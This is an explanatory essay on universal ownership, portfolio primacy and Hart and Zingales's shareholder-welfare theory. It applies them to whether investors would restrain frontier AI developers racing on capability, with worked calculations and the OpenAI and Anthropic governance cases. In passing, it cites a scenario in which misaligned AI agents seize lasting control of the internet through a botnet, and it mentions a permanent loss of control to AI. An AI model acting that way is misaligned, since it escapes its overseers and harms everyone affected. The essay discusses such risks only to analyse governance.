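# Universal owners, shareholder welfare and the case for AI firms to avoid systemic risk

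## What investors own and which risks they cannot escape

Universal ownership theory concerns large investors, such as pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, that hold shares in nearly every listed company and so in effect own a slice of the whole economy. When one company does damage across that economy, the investor's other holdings lose value. Some writers on finance conclude that such an investor, a "universal owner", should want each company to avoid the damage even if this reduces the company's profit. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) reach a similar conclusion from a different premise in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They argue that shareholders have moral concerns, and that companies should serve shareholders' overall welfare, including those concerns, rather than only their wealth.

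Both arguments apply to the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies compete on speed, and many of their employees think the pace is dangerous. If the companies' owners stood to lose from the danger, or simply objected to it, they might restrain the companies in a way that competition does not. To judge that idea, we need to know how people own companies and which risks investors can get rid of.

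### Shares, votes and the chain of ownership

A share is a claim on part of a company's profits, usually with a vote attached. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and oversees the business. They also vote at the annual meeting on proposals from management or other shareholders.

Companies traditionally give each share one vote, but they can issue classes of shares with different voting power. At Meta, public shares carry one vote and insiders' shares carry ten, which gave the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, majority control with 13.6% of the equity, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024). The AI developer Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, provides for a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no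 claim on profits. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds that share, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects most of the board. The OECD (2026) found that 60% of countries now allow shares with unequal votes, up from 44% in 2020.

Most large shareholdings involve a chain of people acting for other people. If a nurse's employer pays into a pension fund, the nurse is the beneficiary and the fund is the asset owner, an institution that holds money for beneficiaries or for a state. The fund may hire an asset manager, such as BlackRock or Vanguard, under a contract called a mandate. The manager buys the shares and usually votes them. The last link in the chain is the board of the company whose shares it buys. Someone who invests directly in a manager's fund has no pension fund in between but still leaves the voting to the manager. Hart and Zingales stress that the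 ultimate shareholders are ordinary people, who care about more than money.

About 44,000 companies had shares on the world's stock markets at the end of 2024, with a combined value of $125 trillion, according to ICSI, the Indian institute of company secretaries. Institutions own nearly half of that value (OECD, 2025). In the United States, asset managers alone hold 65% of listed equity, and in Britain they hold 59%, according to *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* (de Oliveira, De La Cruz and Tank, 2026). Giné (2025), in *How Institutional Investors Have Changed Governance Mechanisms Around The World*, found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street rank among the top five shareholders in 90% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. But the OECD also notes that in nearly half of listed companies worldwide, the three biggest shareholders control more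 than half of the equity, so ownership by many diversified institutions is less typical worldwide than in the United States or Britain.

Much of this money sits in index funds, which hold every company in an index, generally in proportion to its size. De Oliveira and colleagues put the assets of index strategies at $26.7 trillion. An active manager who dislikes what a company is doing can sell the shares, but an index manager has to keep them for as long as the company stays in the index. The index manager can then influence the company only through stewardship, which means voting, private dialogue and public pressure. Stewardship costs an index manager more than an active one, because the active manager has already studied the company. In the 2024 meetings that de Oliveira and colleagues examined, across thirteen jurisdictions, management's proposals tended to pass, while shareholders' proposals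 were comparatively rare and more often failed or never came to a vote.

Asset managers and company directors in this chain have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with loyalty and care for another's benefit. Asset managers owe this duty to their clients. As de Oliveira and colleagues explain, they cannot pursue environmental or social goals at the expense of returns unless the client has clearly asked for it. Company directors owe their duty, in the standard Delaware wording, to the corporation and its stockholders. Neither duty is ordinarily owed to the public. Anthropic is a partial exception because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

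### Externalities and the aim of profit

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and is not included in its price. Laster uses the classic example of a factory that can choose between a cheap process that pollutes more and a costlier one that pollutes less. The owners keep all the extra profit from the cheap process but bear only a small part of the harm, because most of the pollution falls on the rest of the community. The factory therefore pollutes more than it would if its owners bore the full cost. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when other firms learn from a company's research without paying for it, and companies then do too little of the activity. Governments can reduce harmful externalities by prohibiting the activity, taxing it according to the damage, or subsidising a cleaner substitute.

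The conventional view is that that work belongs to governments, and that a company should maximize shareholder value, meaning the market value of its shares. In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) held that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and must follow their desires, "which generally will be to make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. He argued that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits while it "stays within the rules of the game", meaning it competes openly and freely without deception or fraud.

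Friedman's reason was partly political. An executive who spends more on cutting pollution than the law or the company's interest requires is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which in a democracy are tasks for elected officials. Friedman made the same complaint about activist shareholders who push a company into such spending against the will of the others. But the executive's duty is to do what the owners want, and he assumed only that they "generally" want to make money. That assumption may not hold for every owner or every decision.

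### What diversification removes and what it leaves

The shareholder Friedman describes could own stock in just one company, but institutional investors spread most of their money across hundreds or thousands. This lowers their risk without reducing returns much.

Suppose that every company's shares return 6% in an average year. Conditions common to all companies are equally likely to add or subtract 10 percentage points. Each company's own luck, such as a failed product or a successful lawsuit, is equally likely to add or subtract another 30, independently of every other company. An investor who owns one company then faces four equally likely results: 46%, 26%, −14% and −34%. An investor who divides the same money equally among a thousand companies will get close to one of two results: 16% in a good year for the market or −4% in a bad one. About half of the companies have good luck and half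 bad, so the 30s roughly cancel, leaving the 10s, which have the same sign for every company.

Economists measure the spread with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a year's result from the average. Here it equals the square root of 10² + 30²/*n*, where *n* is the number of companies.

| Companies held | Spread from companies' own luck | Spread from the whole market | Total spread |
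| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The part that shrinks as the investor adds companies is idiosyncratic risk, which is specific to one company. The part that stays at 10 is systematic risk. An index fund still carries some idiosyncratic risk because it holds more of the bigger companies. If one company makes up 8% of the fund, its own 30-point swing moves the whole fund by 2.4 points. An investor can cut systematic risk by moving money out of shares and into cash, but whoever buys the shares then carries that risk, and a fund with a large part of a country's savings has limited room to sell. *Universal Owners*, by the actuary Neil Mitchell, defines these investors as those who own so representative a slice of the economy that they cannot diversify away from large risks to the whole system.

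Systematic risk is the extent to which share prices move together. It is easy to confuse with systemic harm, which is damage that one firm or industry spreads through the economy or society as a whole. Systemic harm can cause share prices to move together, but either can occur without the other. When a central bank raises interest rates, most shares can fall on the same day though no company has done anything wrong. A company can also do widespread damage that barely affects share prices. The plaintiff in the Meta case relied on press reports that the company's internal research had linked Instagram to worse body image among teenage girls. If those reports are right, the harm reached a great many people, but most of it fell on girls and their families rather than on other companies' profits.

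Investors have a financial interest where the two overlap. In the invented case, nobody chose whether the market had a good year or a bad one. But if one company's conduct could make bad years more frequent, the investor with a thousand companies would lose money on all of them as a result, and buying more companies would not help.

### The race between AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are leading examples. They are in a race because each gains by reaching the next level of capability before the others, but the danger from haste falls on everybody. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calls this a hazard externality because a lab bears only part of the hazard its speed adds. This works like the factory's smoke, except that the harm to others is possible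 rather than certain.

People inside the companies describe the pressure in similar terms. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Amodei argued that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that safety work needed time to catch up. Under the slowdown he proposed, companies would continue training models but take long enough to make them safe, and outside evaluators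 would confirm that they had.

Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei's essay appeared, which gives Amodei an interest in how his argument sounds. Karpf does not trust Amodei to set the pace, but he accepts the diagnosis and writes of "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Shareholders have a part in this race because they supply the money that the developers are competing for.

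### Recoverable and terminal catastrophe

How much investors could lose from the AI race depends on the kind of disaster it might cause. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by their scope and by whether the people affected can endure them. For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. For a country or a people, his examples are a recession and a genocide. For the world, they are a thinning ozone layer and an existential risk, such as human extinction.

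For an investor, the line falls in a somewhat different place. A recoverable catastrophe destroys much wealth and many lives, but markets and investors survive. "Recoverable" describes the economy, not the victims. Stock exchanges have stayed open during several genocides in other countries. Amodei suggests that within six to twelve months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take lasting control of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a recoverable catastrophe for investors. The loss would be enormous, but still less than 1% of the value of the world's listed companies.

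A terminal catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI, would make every portfolio worthless to its owners. A pension fund can include a recoverable catastrophe in its forecasts as a bad year or decade, but it cannot include a terminal one because the forecasts assume the fund will still be paying pensioners afterwards. A shareholder who cares whether other people survive can object to both kinds of catastrophe, whatever the forecasts show.

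Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of both kinds of danger. It lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and cautions that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers rely on diversification too. They can pool many separate losses, but not the losses from a single event that hits all their customers at once, and an investor who holds shares in a thousand companies is in much the same position. Investors may therefore have their own reasons to want AI companies to be slower and safer.

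## The financial case for diversified owners to oppose systemic harm

Portfolio primacy is the view that investors should maximize the value of their whole portfolio, even at the expense of one company in it. People who hold this view think restraint by one company can leave a diversified investor richer, so they are not asking investors to give up money for the public good.

Hansen and Lott (1996) argued in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* that when companies impose externalities on one another, diversified shareholders want them to maximize the value of the whole portfolio, not their individual market values. Each company therefore has to count the costs and benefits that its decisions bring to the others.

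Their argument covers every kind of externality between companies. A factory may pollute the water that a brewery uses, or an airline may cut its fares and take passengers from a rival. An investor who owns all four companies would like the factory to pollute less, but would also like the airlines to stop undercutting each other, which would mean higher fares for passengers. Anyone who wants to use this reasoning for the public good has to explain how to get less pollution without higher fares.

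### When an owner loses from a company's gain

Suppose a company can take an action that would add *G* to its own value and remove *L* from the combined value of all other listed companies. A fund owns a share *a* of the company and a share *m* of the rest of the market. The action changes the value of the fund's holdings by *aG* − *mL*. The fund therefore loses money, and has a financial reason to oppose the action, when

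*mL* > *aG*

The legal scholar Madison Condon gives much the same condition in words in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2021). She argues that a diversified owner should want to curb an externality if its share of the cost of doing so is lower than its share of the benefit to the whole portfolio.

Take an action that gains the company $10 billion and costs other listed companies $15 billion. Different owners would fare as follows:

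| Owner | Share of the company | Share of the rest of the market | Gain | Loss | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index fund | 1% | 1% | $100 million | $150 million | −$50 million |
| Larger index fund | 5% | 5% | $500 million | $750 million | −$250 million |
| Fund with a double stake in the company | 2% | 1% | $200 million | $150 million | +$50 million |
| Founder | 20% | none | $2 billion | none | +$2 billion |

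When a fund owns the same share of every company, *a* and *m* cancel out and the condition becomes *L* > *G*. Such a fund, whatever its size, loses from any action that destroys more market value than it creates. Its size affects whether opposing the action is worth the trouble. A fund with a thousandth of one percent of every company loses only $50,000, which would not pay for much of a campaign. Mitchell points out that small funds that track the market have the same interest as big ones but are tempted to let others oppose the action.

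The founder gains forty times what the first index fund loses, so the two have opposite interests and the founder has far more at stake. A fund with no shares in the company would lose from any action that costs the market anything, but could not vote against such an action.

*L* includes only losses to listed companies. If the same action also cost households $100 billion without reducing company profits, every figure in the table would stay the same.

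### Universal owners

The term "universal owner" entered discussions of corporate governance in the 1990s, according to the Columbia law professor Jeffrey Gordon, and the people who used it then had pension funds in mind. *Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon 2022) cites Robert Monks and Nell Minow, who wrote in 1996 that pension funds could concern themselves with pollution, vocational education and retraining. An owner invested in only one company or industry would reject those expenses because they would put it at a disadvantage against competitors. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000) and expected universal owners to take a growing part in making public policy.

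The idea became better known with PRI and UNEP FI's *Universal Ownership*, published in 2011. PRI is a UN-backed network of investors, and UNEP FI is the finance initiative of the UN Environment Programme. They commissioned the research firm Trucost to estimate the global cost of environmental damage. Trucost put it at $6.6 trillion for 2008, or 11% of global GDP, and attributed $2.15 trillion of that to the 3,000 largest listed companies. Carbon emissions made up about two thirds of the $6.6 trillion, according to Oxfam. The trade publication IPE compared the total with the $5.4 trillion that pension funds lost in the 2007–08 downturn.

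Some of this cost comes back to investors. One company's pollution can raise other companies' taxes, insurance premiums, clean-up bills and supply prices. PRI and UNEP FI estimated that environmental costs could put more than half of company earnings at risk in a global stock portfolio. But a fund with 1% of every listed company did not lose 1% of the $2.15 trillion in 2008, because much of the damage fell on people's health, public budgets and land that no listed company owns, and some of it will fall on people not yet born. A universal owner has fewer externalities than the owner of a single company but still has some, so Oxfam's blog went too far in claiming that "there are no externalities for a universal owner".

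The two organisations wanted investors to act together, which would make them less tempted to leave the work to others. PRI also advised them to press governments for rules that make companies bear the costs they cause. A fund can own the whole market and still do none of this. *Pension Funds as Universal Owners* (Urwin, 2011) defines universal owners as those who recognize that they own a slice of the economy and change their behaviour accordingly. Many funds with suitable portfolios do not meet that definition. Mitchell notes that Benjamin Richardson, an academic critic, called the whole theory "premature" in 2015.

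The Shareholder Commons, an advocacy group founded by the lawyer Frederick Alexander, has tried to put the theory into practice. Alexander argued in 2020 that the world's investors are the right people to make the collective decisions that a sustainable economy needs, and people connected with the group proclaimed 2021 "Year One of the Universal Owner". The securities scholar John Coffee argued that diversified investors want disclosure about companies' environmental and social conduct because it affects the risk of the whole portfolio. The plaintiff in the Meta case tried to make portfolio interests part of directors' legal duties, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) describes.

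### What an oil company's emissions cost BlackRock

Condon asked why large index investors had been pressing oil companies to cut their emissions, when corporate law assumes that shareholders want each company to be as valuable as possible. The investors usually said that the cuts were good for the oil companies, which needed to prepare for tighter rules and cheaper renewable energy. If so, shareholders with large stakes in those companies should have wanted the cuts just as much. Condon found that these shareholders seemed to support climate resolutions less than the index investors did, and concluded that the index investors were protecting the rest of their portfolios.

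To see whether this could make financial sense, Condon imagined BlackRock forcing Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40% each. She assumed that each company's share price would fall by 20%, which would cost BlackRock $6.3 billion. To estimate the benefit, she used DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of how emissions affect the climate and the economy. She ran it once with emissions on their usual path and once with 1% of the world's industrial emissions removed every year until 2100. The difference in damage over a hundred years, discounted at 7% a year, was worth $9.7 billion to BlackRock's portfolio, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

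Condon's 7% discount rate makes the estimated benefit smaller than a lower rate would. At 7%, a dollar of damage fifty years away counts for about three cents today, and a dollar of damage a hundred years away counts for about a tenth of a cent. However, Condon assumed the 20% fall in share prices, and a 31% fall would have eliminated the gain.

A bigger difficulty is that other companies might pump the oil that Exxon and Chevron left in the ground. Kahan and Rock (2023) warn that competitors' responses could cancel the benefit and leave universal owners with only the losses. On Condon's figures, the intervention stops being profitable for them if competitors replace a little more than a third of the avoided emissions. Some of those competitors are state-owned companies in which BlackRock has no vote. Condon called the calculation an oversimplification and left the effects on supply and demand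 to fuller models. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) expressed "very modest expectations" of what portfolio primacy could do about climate change.

Even so, the calculation is useful because it replaces a general claim about shared interests with quantities that people can dispute. It shows that a fund can have good financial reasons to accept a fall of billions of dollars in the value of two of its largest energy holdings, but whether it does depends on how much harm the intervention prevents.

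### Gordon's narrower version

In Condon's account, BlackRock gains because its portfolio's expected value goes up. Gordon makes a different case for intervention, which he calls systematic stewardship. He wants diversified funds to concentrate on reducing systematic risk, even if this lowers their average return somewhat.

The invented market from the previous section shows how that could be a good bargain. Its average return was 6%, with a 10-point swing common to all companies. Suppose more cautious behaviour by companies lowered the average to 5.9% and the swing to 9 points. Investors would then get about 0.66 points of return for each point of risk, up from 0.60. Most would prefer that, though a fund that cared only about average returns would object.

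Gordon thinks his proposal fits ordinary portfolio theory, in which investors care about risk as well as return. A fund manager who works to improve one company's performance does not help a diversified client much. In Gordon's example, Burger King can do better mainly by taking customers from McDonald's, and an index fund owns both. Reducing the risk of a financial crisis would help every company in the fund.

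Standard models of share prices treat market-wide risk as something investors have to accept. Gordon argues that investors can change some of it, because it depends partly on what governments and companies do. He also points to research on "rare disasters", which suggests that the mere possibility of a crash holds share prices down. If so, investors would gain from a lower risk of disaster even in years when none occurs.

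Gordon's clearest case is a bank so large that its failure would spread through the economy. An activist shareholder might urge such a bank to take bigger risks for higher profits. An investor who owned only that bank might agree, but an index fund should side with cautious managers, because the bank's failure would also hurt its other holdings. Between October 2007 and March 2009, the S&P 500 fell by 57% and American shares lost nearly $8 trillion. In a review for the British government, David Walker partly blamed institutional investors for failing to restrain the banks, and Britain adopted a stewardship code in response. Gordon thinks the code's drafters missed the best reason for it, which is that a big bank's failure damages an investor's entire portfolio.

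Gordon's other main candidate is climate change, and he more tentatively adds social instability. All three risks would do their damage through the real economy, so workers and consumers would also benefit if investors reduced them. That is his answer to the problem of the two airlines. When airlines stop competing, their owners gain at the passengers' expense, but almost nobody gains from a banking collapse. He accepts that preventing one may still raise some prices.

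Gordon is more sceptical than most writers on universal ownership about what investors can replace. He says the theory's grander forms depend on a "four-way sleight of hand". The people whose money the funds invest have interests apart from their portfolios, and many other people own few shares or none. Much of the economy is in private companies that index funds don't hold. Governments will not hand their power to asset managers.

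He also expects funds to be cautious because their fees are so low. A manager who charges 0.1% a year would lose only $50,000 in annual fees on the index fund's $50 million loss in the table above. A crash would be far more serious for the manager, since a 57% fall in the fund's value would also cut fees by 57%. Gordon therefore recommends "rational reticence", in which funds support better disclosure of risks and mostly vote on other shareholders' proposals without starting their own campaigns.

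Large investors already apply some rules across their whole portfolios. Many oppose staggered boards, where only some directors face election each year, at every company they invest in, though there is evidence that some companies do better with them. In a reply to Kahan and Rock, Gordon (2023) observed that portfolio investors now shape how public companies run themselves. Systematic stewardship would extend that influence from rules about boards to the risks that companies create for others, which is a much more contentious subject.

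### Which AI harms fit the argument

Some investors have begun to sort AI risks along these lines. *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, written by Makinde and Lee for the Canadian non-profit SHARE, separates risks to a single company, such as lawsuits and lost customers, from harm to people and the environment, such as discrimination in lending. It treats risks as systemic when they affect assets across industries or regions. Its examples include job losses, skills gaps, control of technologies and the effects of AI on productivity and the climate.

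Their table leaves out financial crises, major cyberattacks and pandemics, which fit the financial argument better than most of what it includes. Each could hurt many companies at once. Gordon notes that a single bank's failure can shake the whole market, as Lehman Brothers' did in 2008, whereas no single oil company can do so by changing the climate. A frontier developer may be more like the bank, because it might be able to cause one of these harms on its own.

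These harms are uncertain, so an investor has to multiply the size of the loss by how much the action raises its probability. Suppose a developer gains $10 billion by releasing a model before it finishes testing. A fund that owns the same fraction of every company should object if the added probability of a disaster, multiplied by what the disaster would cost other listed companies, is more than $10 billion.

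The argument is strongest for financial instability. If many banks and funds relied on the same few AI models, a shared error could lead them to sell the same assets or stop lending at the same time. The fund should object to the early release if it adds more than a one-in-800 chance of a crisis that causes a loss of $8 trillion, as in 2007–09. That figure overstates the lasting loss to a patient investor, because share prices later recovered. If only a quarter of the loss were lasting, the threshold would be one in 200.

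A cyberattack could reach companies in every industry through the software and networks they share. If the botnet that Amodei described did $500 billion of damage, all of it to listed companies, the fund would object only if the early release raised the probability of the attack by more than 2 percentage points. If half of the damage fell on households, governments and private firms instead, the threshold would rise to 4 percentage points. An investor could be as alarmed by the evidence as the developer's safety staff and still expect to gain financially from the release.

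If an AI system helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, a resulting pandemic would similarly disrupt most businesses through illness and closures, but share prices are a poor measure of the harm. American shares fell by about a third in early 2020 and regained the loss within six months, while Covid-19 went on killing people. Heavy government spending helped the recovery, and technology companies did especially well. A deadlier disease could do much more lasting damage to companies, though deaths would still enter the investor's calculation only through their effect on profits.

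The calculation also has to include AI's benefits to other companies. If early release would bring the developer's customers $20 billion in higher productivity, a fund that owns those customers would lose that benefit if the release were delayed. The fund should then object only if early release adds more than about a one-in-270 chance of the $8 trillion crisis, instead of one in 800. An owner who expected large enough benefits and small enough risks would have a financial reason to want the developer to go faster.

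## Hart and Zingales on shareholder welfare

An investor who cares only about returns has no reason to object when a company harms people without hurting other companies. Hart and Zingales (2017) model this kind of harm, in which a company damages people elsewhere in the economy or abroad but none of the damage reaches its shareholders. Shareholders who object do so on moral grounds, so the argument differs in kind from portfolio primacy.

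Hart and Zingales think many shareholders would object. People buy electric cars, free-range chicken and fair trade coffee when cheaper products would serve them just as well. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to reduce pollution damage by $120 should want a company they partly own to do the same.

### How a shareholder votes

The company in the model chooses between a clean action and a dirty one. The dirty action earns more but causes damage, which Hart and Zingales measure in money. Social surplus is profit minus damage. In their numerical example, the two actions compare as follows:

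| Action | Profit | Damage to others | Social surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | $100 | none | $100 |
| Dirty | $150 | $60 | $90 |

Society is $10 better off with the clean action, but the owners are $50 worse off.

Each shareholder gives a weight between 0 and 1, called lambda (λ), to social surplus and the remaining weight to profit. Because profit appears in both parts, lambda ends up multiplying only the damage. A person with a lambda of 0 ignores the damage, and a person with a lambda of 1 minds a dollar of damage to a stranger as much as a dollar of lost profit. Someone who owns a fraction *α* of the company therefore values the dirty action at *α*(150 − 60λ) and the clean one at 100*α*. The size of the stake cancels out, and the shareholder votes for clean when

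λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage

Here lambda must exceed 50/60, or 5/6. Few people care that much about strangers, but the threshold is high because the damage is only slightly larger than the profit at stake. If the damage were $500, a lambda above 0.1 would be enough.

Hart and Zingales also assume that people take damage into account only when they feel responsible for it. Someone who drops litter by mistake may pick it up, yet walk past a stranger's litter. In the same way, an investor may pay full price for shares in a tobacco company and still vote against its worst practices. A vote matters only if it decides the result, so a sensible shareholder votes as if it will, and therefore feels responsible for the outcome.

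### Harm that nobody can pay to undo

Friedman's followers would tell the company to earn the $150 and let its owners spend the extra $50 on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree about charity. If a company gives $50 to a charity that does $50 worth of good, the ratio in the voting rule is 1, which no lambda can exceed. Every shareholder would rather have the money and choose their own charity. Giving is separable from the company's business because the owners can do it just as well themselves.

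In slides from 2019 based on his work with Hart, Zingales traces Friedman's conclusion to three assumptions: that companies should serve their shareholders, that shareholders care only about money, and that any who do care about more can use their dividends to reverse the company's harm at no extra cost. Zingales accepts the first and rejects the other two. It is cheaper not to pollute than to pollute and clean up, and cheaper not to sell assault weapons than to sell them and protect every public place. In such cases the profit and the damage are inseparable, and only the company can prevent the damage cheaply.

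A catastrophe is the clearest case of inseparable harm. Shareholders could not use their dividends to reverse deaths, and after human extinction no one would be left to spend them. Before a disaster, shareholders could put some of the extra profit into safety research elsewhere, but Friedman's argument would hold only if that research reduced the danger as much as the company's own restraint would. Each shareholder would also be tempted to let the others fund the research.

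Suppose delaying a new model would cost an AI developer $10 billion and cut the chance of a $100 trillion loss to other people by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would prevent an expected loss of $100 billion. Under the voting rule, a shareholder should vote for it if their lambda exceeds 10/100, or 0.1, meaning they care more than a tenth as much about other people's losses as about their own.

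The result depends heavily on the estimate of risk. If the delay cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, a lambda above 0.01 would be enough. If it cut the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, the expected benefit would equal the cost and nobody would vote for it. Two shareholders with equally strong consciences could therefore vote differently because they disagree about the technology. In the model, everyone knows how large the damage is, so this disagreement never arises.

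### Amoral drift

A company may end up dirty even if most of its shareholders would vote for it to be clean. Hart and Zingales call this tendency amoral drift and use a takeover to explain it.

Suppose the company in their example has chosen to be clean, so the market values it at $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy every share at a $120 valuation and says that, after winning more than half the shares, they will force out the remaining owners at $110. Shareholders who expect the bid to fail should sell at $120 and buy back at $100, while those who expect it to succeed should sell to avoid getting only $110. Each owns too little to affect the result and so hardly feels responsible for it. They all sell, and the bidder makes the company dirty and gains $30. Directors who see this danger may make the company dirty themselves before anyone bids, to keep their jobs.

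A bidder with a conscience cannot profitably buy a dirty company and clean it up. The owners will not sell for less than $150, and the company is worth only $100 once clean. Each concerned person would prefer that somebody else take the $50 loss, and the bidder does not feel responsible for pollution that other people chose.

Hart and Zingales checked whether this result depends on their view of responsibility. If people felt as guilty about harm they failed to prevent as about harm they caused, someone with a tenth of the company and a lambda of 1 would weigh $6 of guilt against the $50 loss, and still would not bid. The drift would disappear if shareholders followed Kant and acted only as they could want everyone to act. But such people would also never shirk at work or sell an overpriced car, so the assumption would rule out most of the behavior economists try to explain.

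Takeovers of this kind have become rare in the United States. Delaware courts have made it hard to pay the last sellers much less than the first, and boards can adopt a "poison pill", a defence that in practice forces a hostile bidder to win a shareholder vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a duty to maximize market value.

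A founder who fears the drift can keep shares with extra votes, write a mission into the company's charter, or appoint a like-minded board that chooses its own successors. Hart and Zingales doubted that most of these defences would work well. Courts seldom overrule directors' judgement, so a mission is hard to enforce, and a board that nobody can remove may protect incompetent managers.

### Drift at OpenAI

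OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of these defences. OpenAI put its business under a nonprofit board that did not answer to shareholders. In November 2023 that board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days. According to Board Agenda, Tallarita concluded from the episode that even creative governance structures will struggle to contain the profit motive.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers an explanation that Hart and Zingales had not considered. The founders had protected the mission from shareholders, but the pressure came from staff and Microsoft. Both held stakes in OpenAI's future profits. The staff could cripple the company by leaving, and so could Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. The staff threatened to leave together for jobs at Microsoft, while outside investors considered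 valuing their shares at zero. Three months later, a sale of employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter presents this account of the staff's motives as speculation, and some of them may have thought the board was wrong.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, draw a nearly opposite lesson. They think the OpenAI board did too much. It almost destroyed the company, most of its members lost their seats, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, on social questions. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the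 fight that followed, and then gave the distributor what it needed to sell the ice cream in perpetuity.

The two explanations are compatible. A board that has a mission but lacks the support of investors and employees may give in to them or provoke a fight and lose. Hart and Zingales favour a remedy that would give such a board the owners' support.

### The case for votes

Takeovers favour dirty companies, but shareholder votes have no such bias. The result depends on whether most shareholders care enough about the damage to accept lower profits. If they vote for the clean option, all shareholders share the cost, including those who voted against it, so nobody can leave others to pay.

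In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales strengthened the case with an example about Costco, an American retailer that uses antibiotics in raising chickens, which helps bacteria become resistant to the drugs. Suppose three people own Costco equally, and stopping would cost the company 120 but spare the public 180 in harm. Each owner would lose 40. Everyone else would gain a net 100, which is the 180 from the lower risk minus the 80 that the other two owners lose. An owner should therefore vote to stop if their lambda exceeds 40/100, or 0.4.

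With more owners, each has less to lose while the benefit to others stays large. For both Costco and the invented AI delay, the table shows how high a shareholder's lambda must be before they vote for restraint under this rule and under the 2017 rule.

| Equal shareholders | Costco, 2017 rule | Costco, 2022 rule | AI delay, 2017 rule | AI delay, 2022 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
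| 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 0.67 | 0.000002 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 |

Hart and Zingales assumed in 2017 that a person with a millionth of the shares feels responsible for only a millionth of the damage. They did this to stop concern for others from overwhelming a small shareholder's interest in profit. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) called that assumption ad hoc and dropped it. Under the 2022 rule, unlike the 2017 one, almost any shareholder with a conscience therefore votes for any measure that does more good than it costs.

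Much of the argument's optimism depends on that change. A shareholder who would lose one cent may consider all the good the vote would do, or may care only in proportion to that cent. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge experimental evidence that people's concern may not rise in proportion to the size of their impact. If so, a small shareholder's threshold lies somewhere between the two rules, and for the AI delay it could be almost anything below 0.1.

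Broccardo and colleagues applied the 2022 rule to DuPont, a chemical company that in 1984 could have burned a toxic waste product for $19 million instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. The release did an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of DuPont, so burning the waste would have cost them $3.8 million, and they would have needed a lambda slightly above 0.01 to prefer it. An investor with $500,000 spread across the American stock market would have lost 19 cents. Broccardo and colleagues stress that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision. They argue that large owners, whom economists usually welcome because they keep managers honest, have more to lose from good behaviour. OpenAI's employees had so much of their wealth in one company that their position was more like the Bronfmans' than the small investor's.

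Hart and Zingales also compare voting with divestment, or selling the shares of dirty companies. Divestment lowers the share price, but the lower price attracts buyers who do not care about the harm, and their buying reverses most of the fall. If every company faced DuPont's choice and no investor had a lambda above 0.04, nobody in the model would divest and no company would become clean. Voting would make every company clean as long as most investors cared at all about the harm. If most did not, voting would achieve nothing, but divestment by a committed minority might do some good. Divestment campaigns can also change people's minds by keeping an issue in the news, which the model leaves out.

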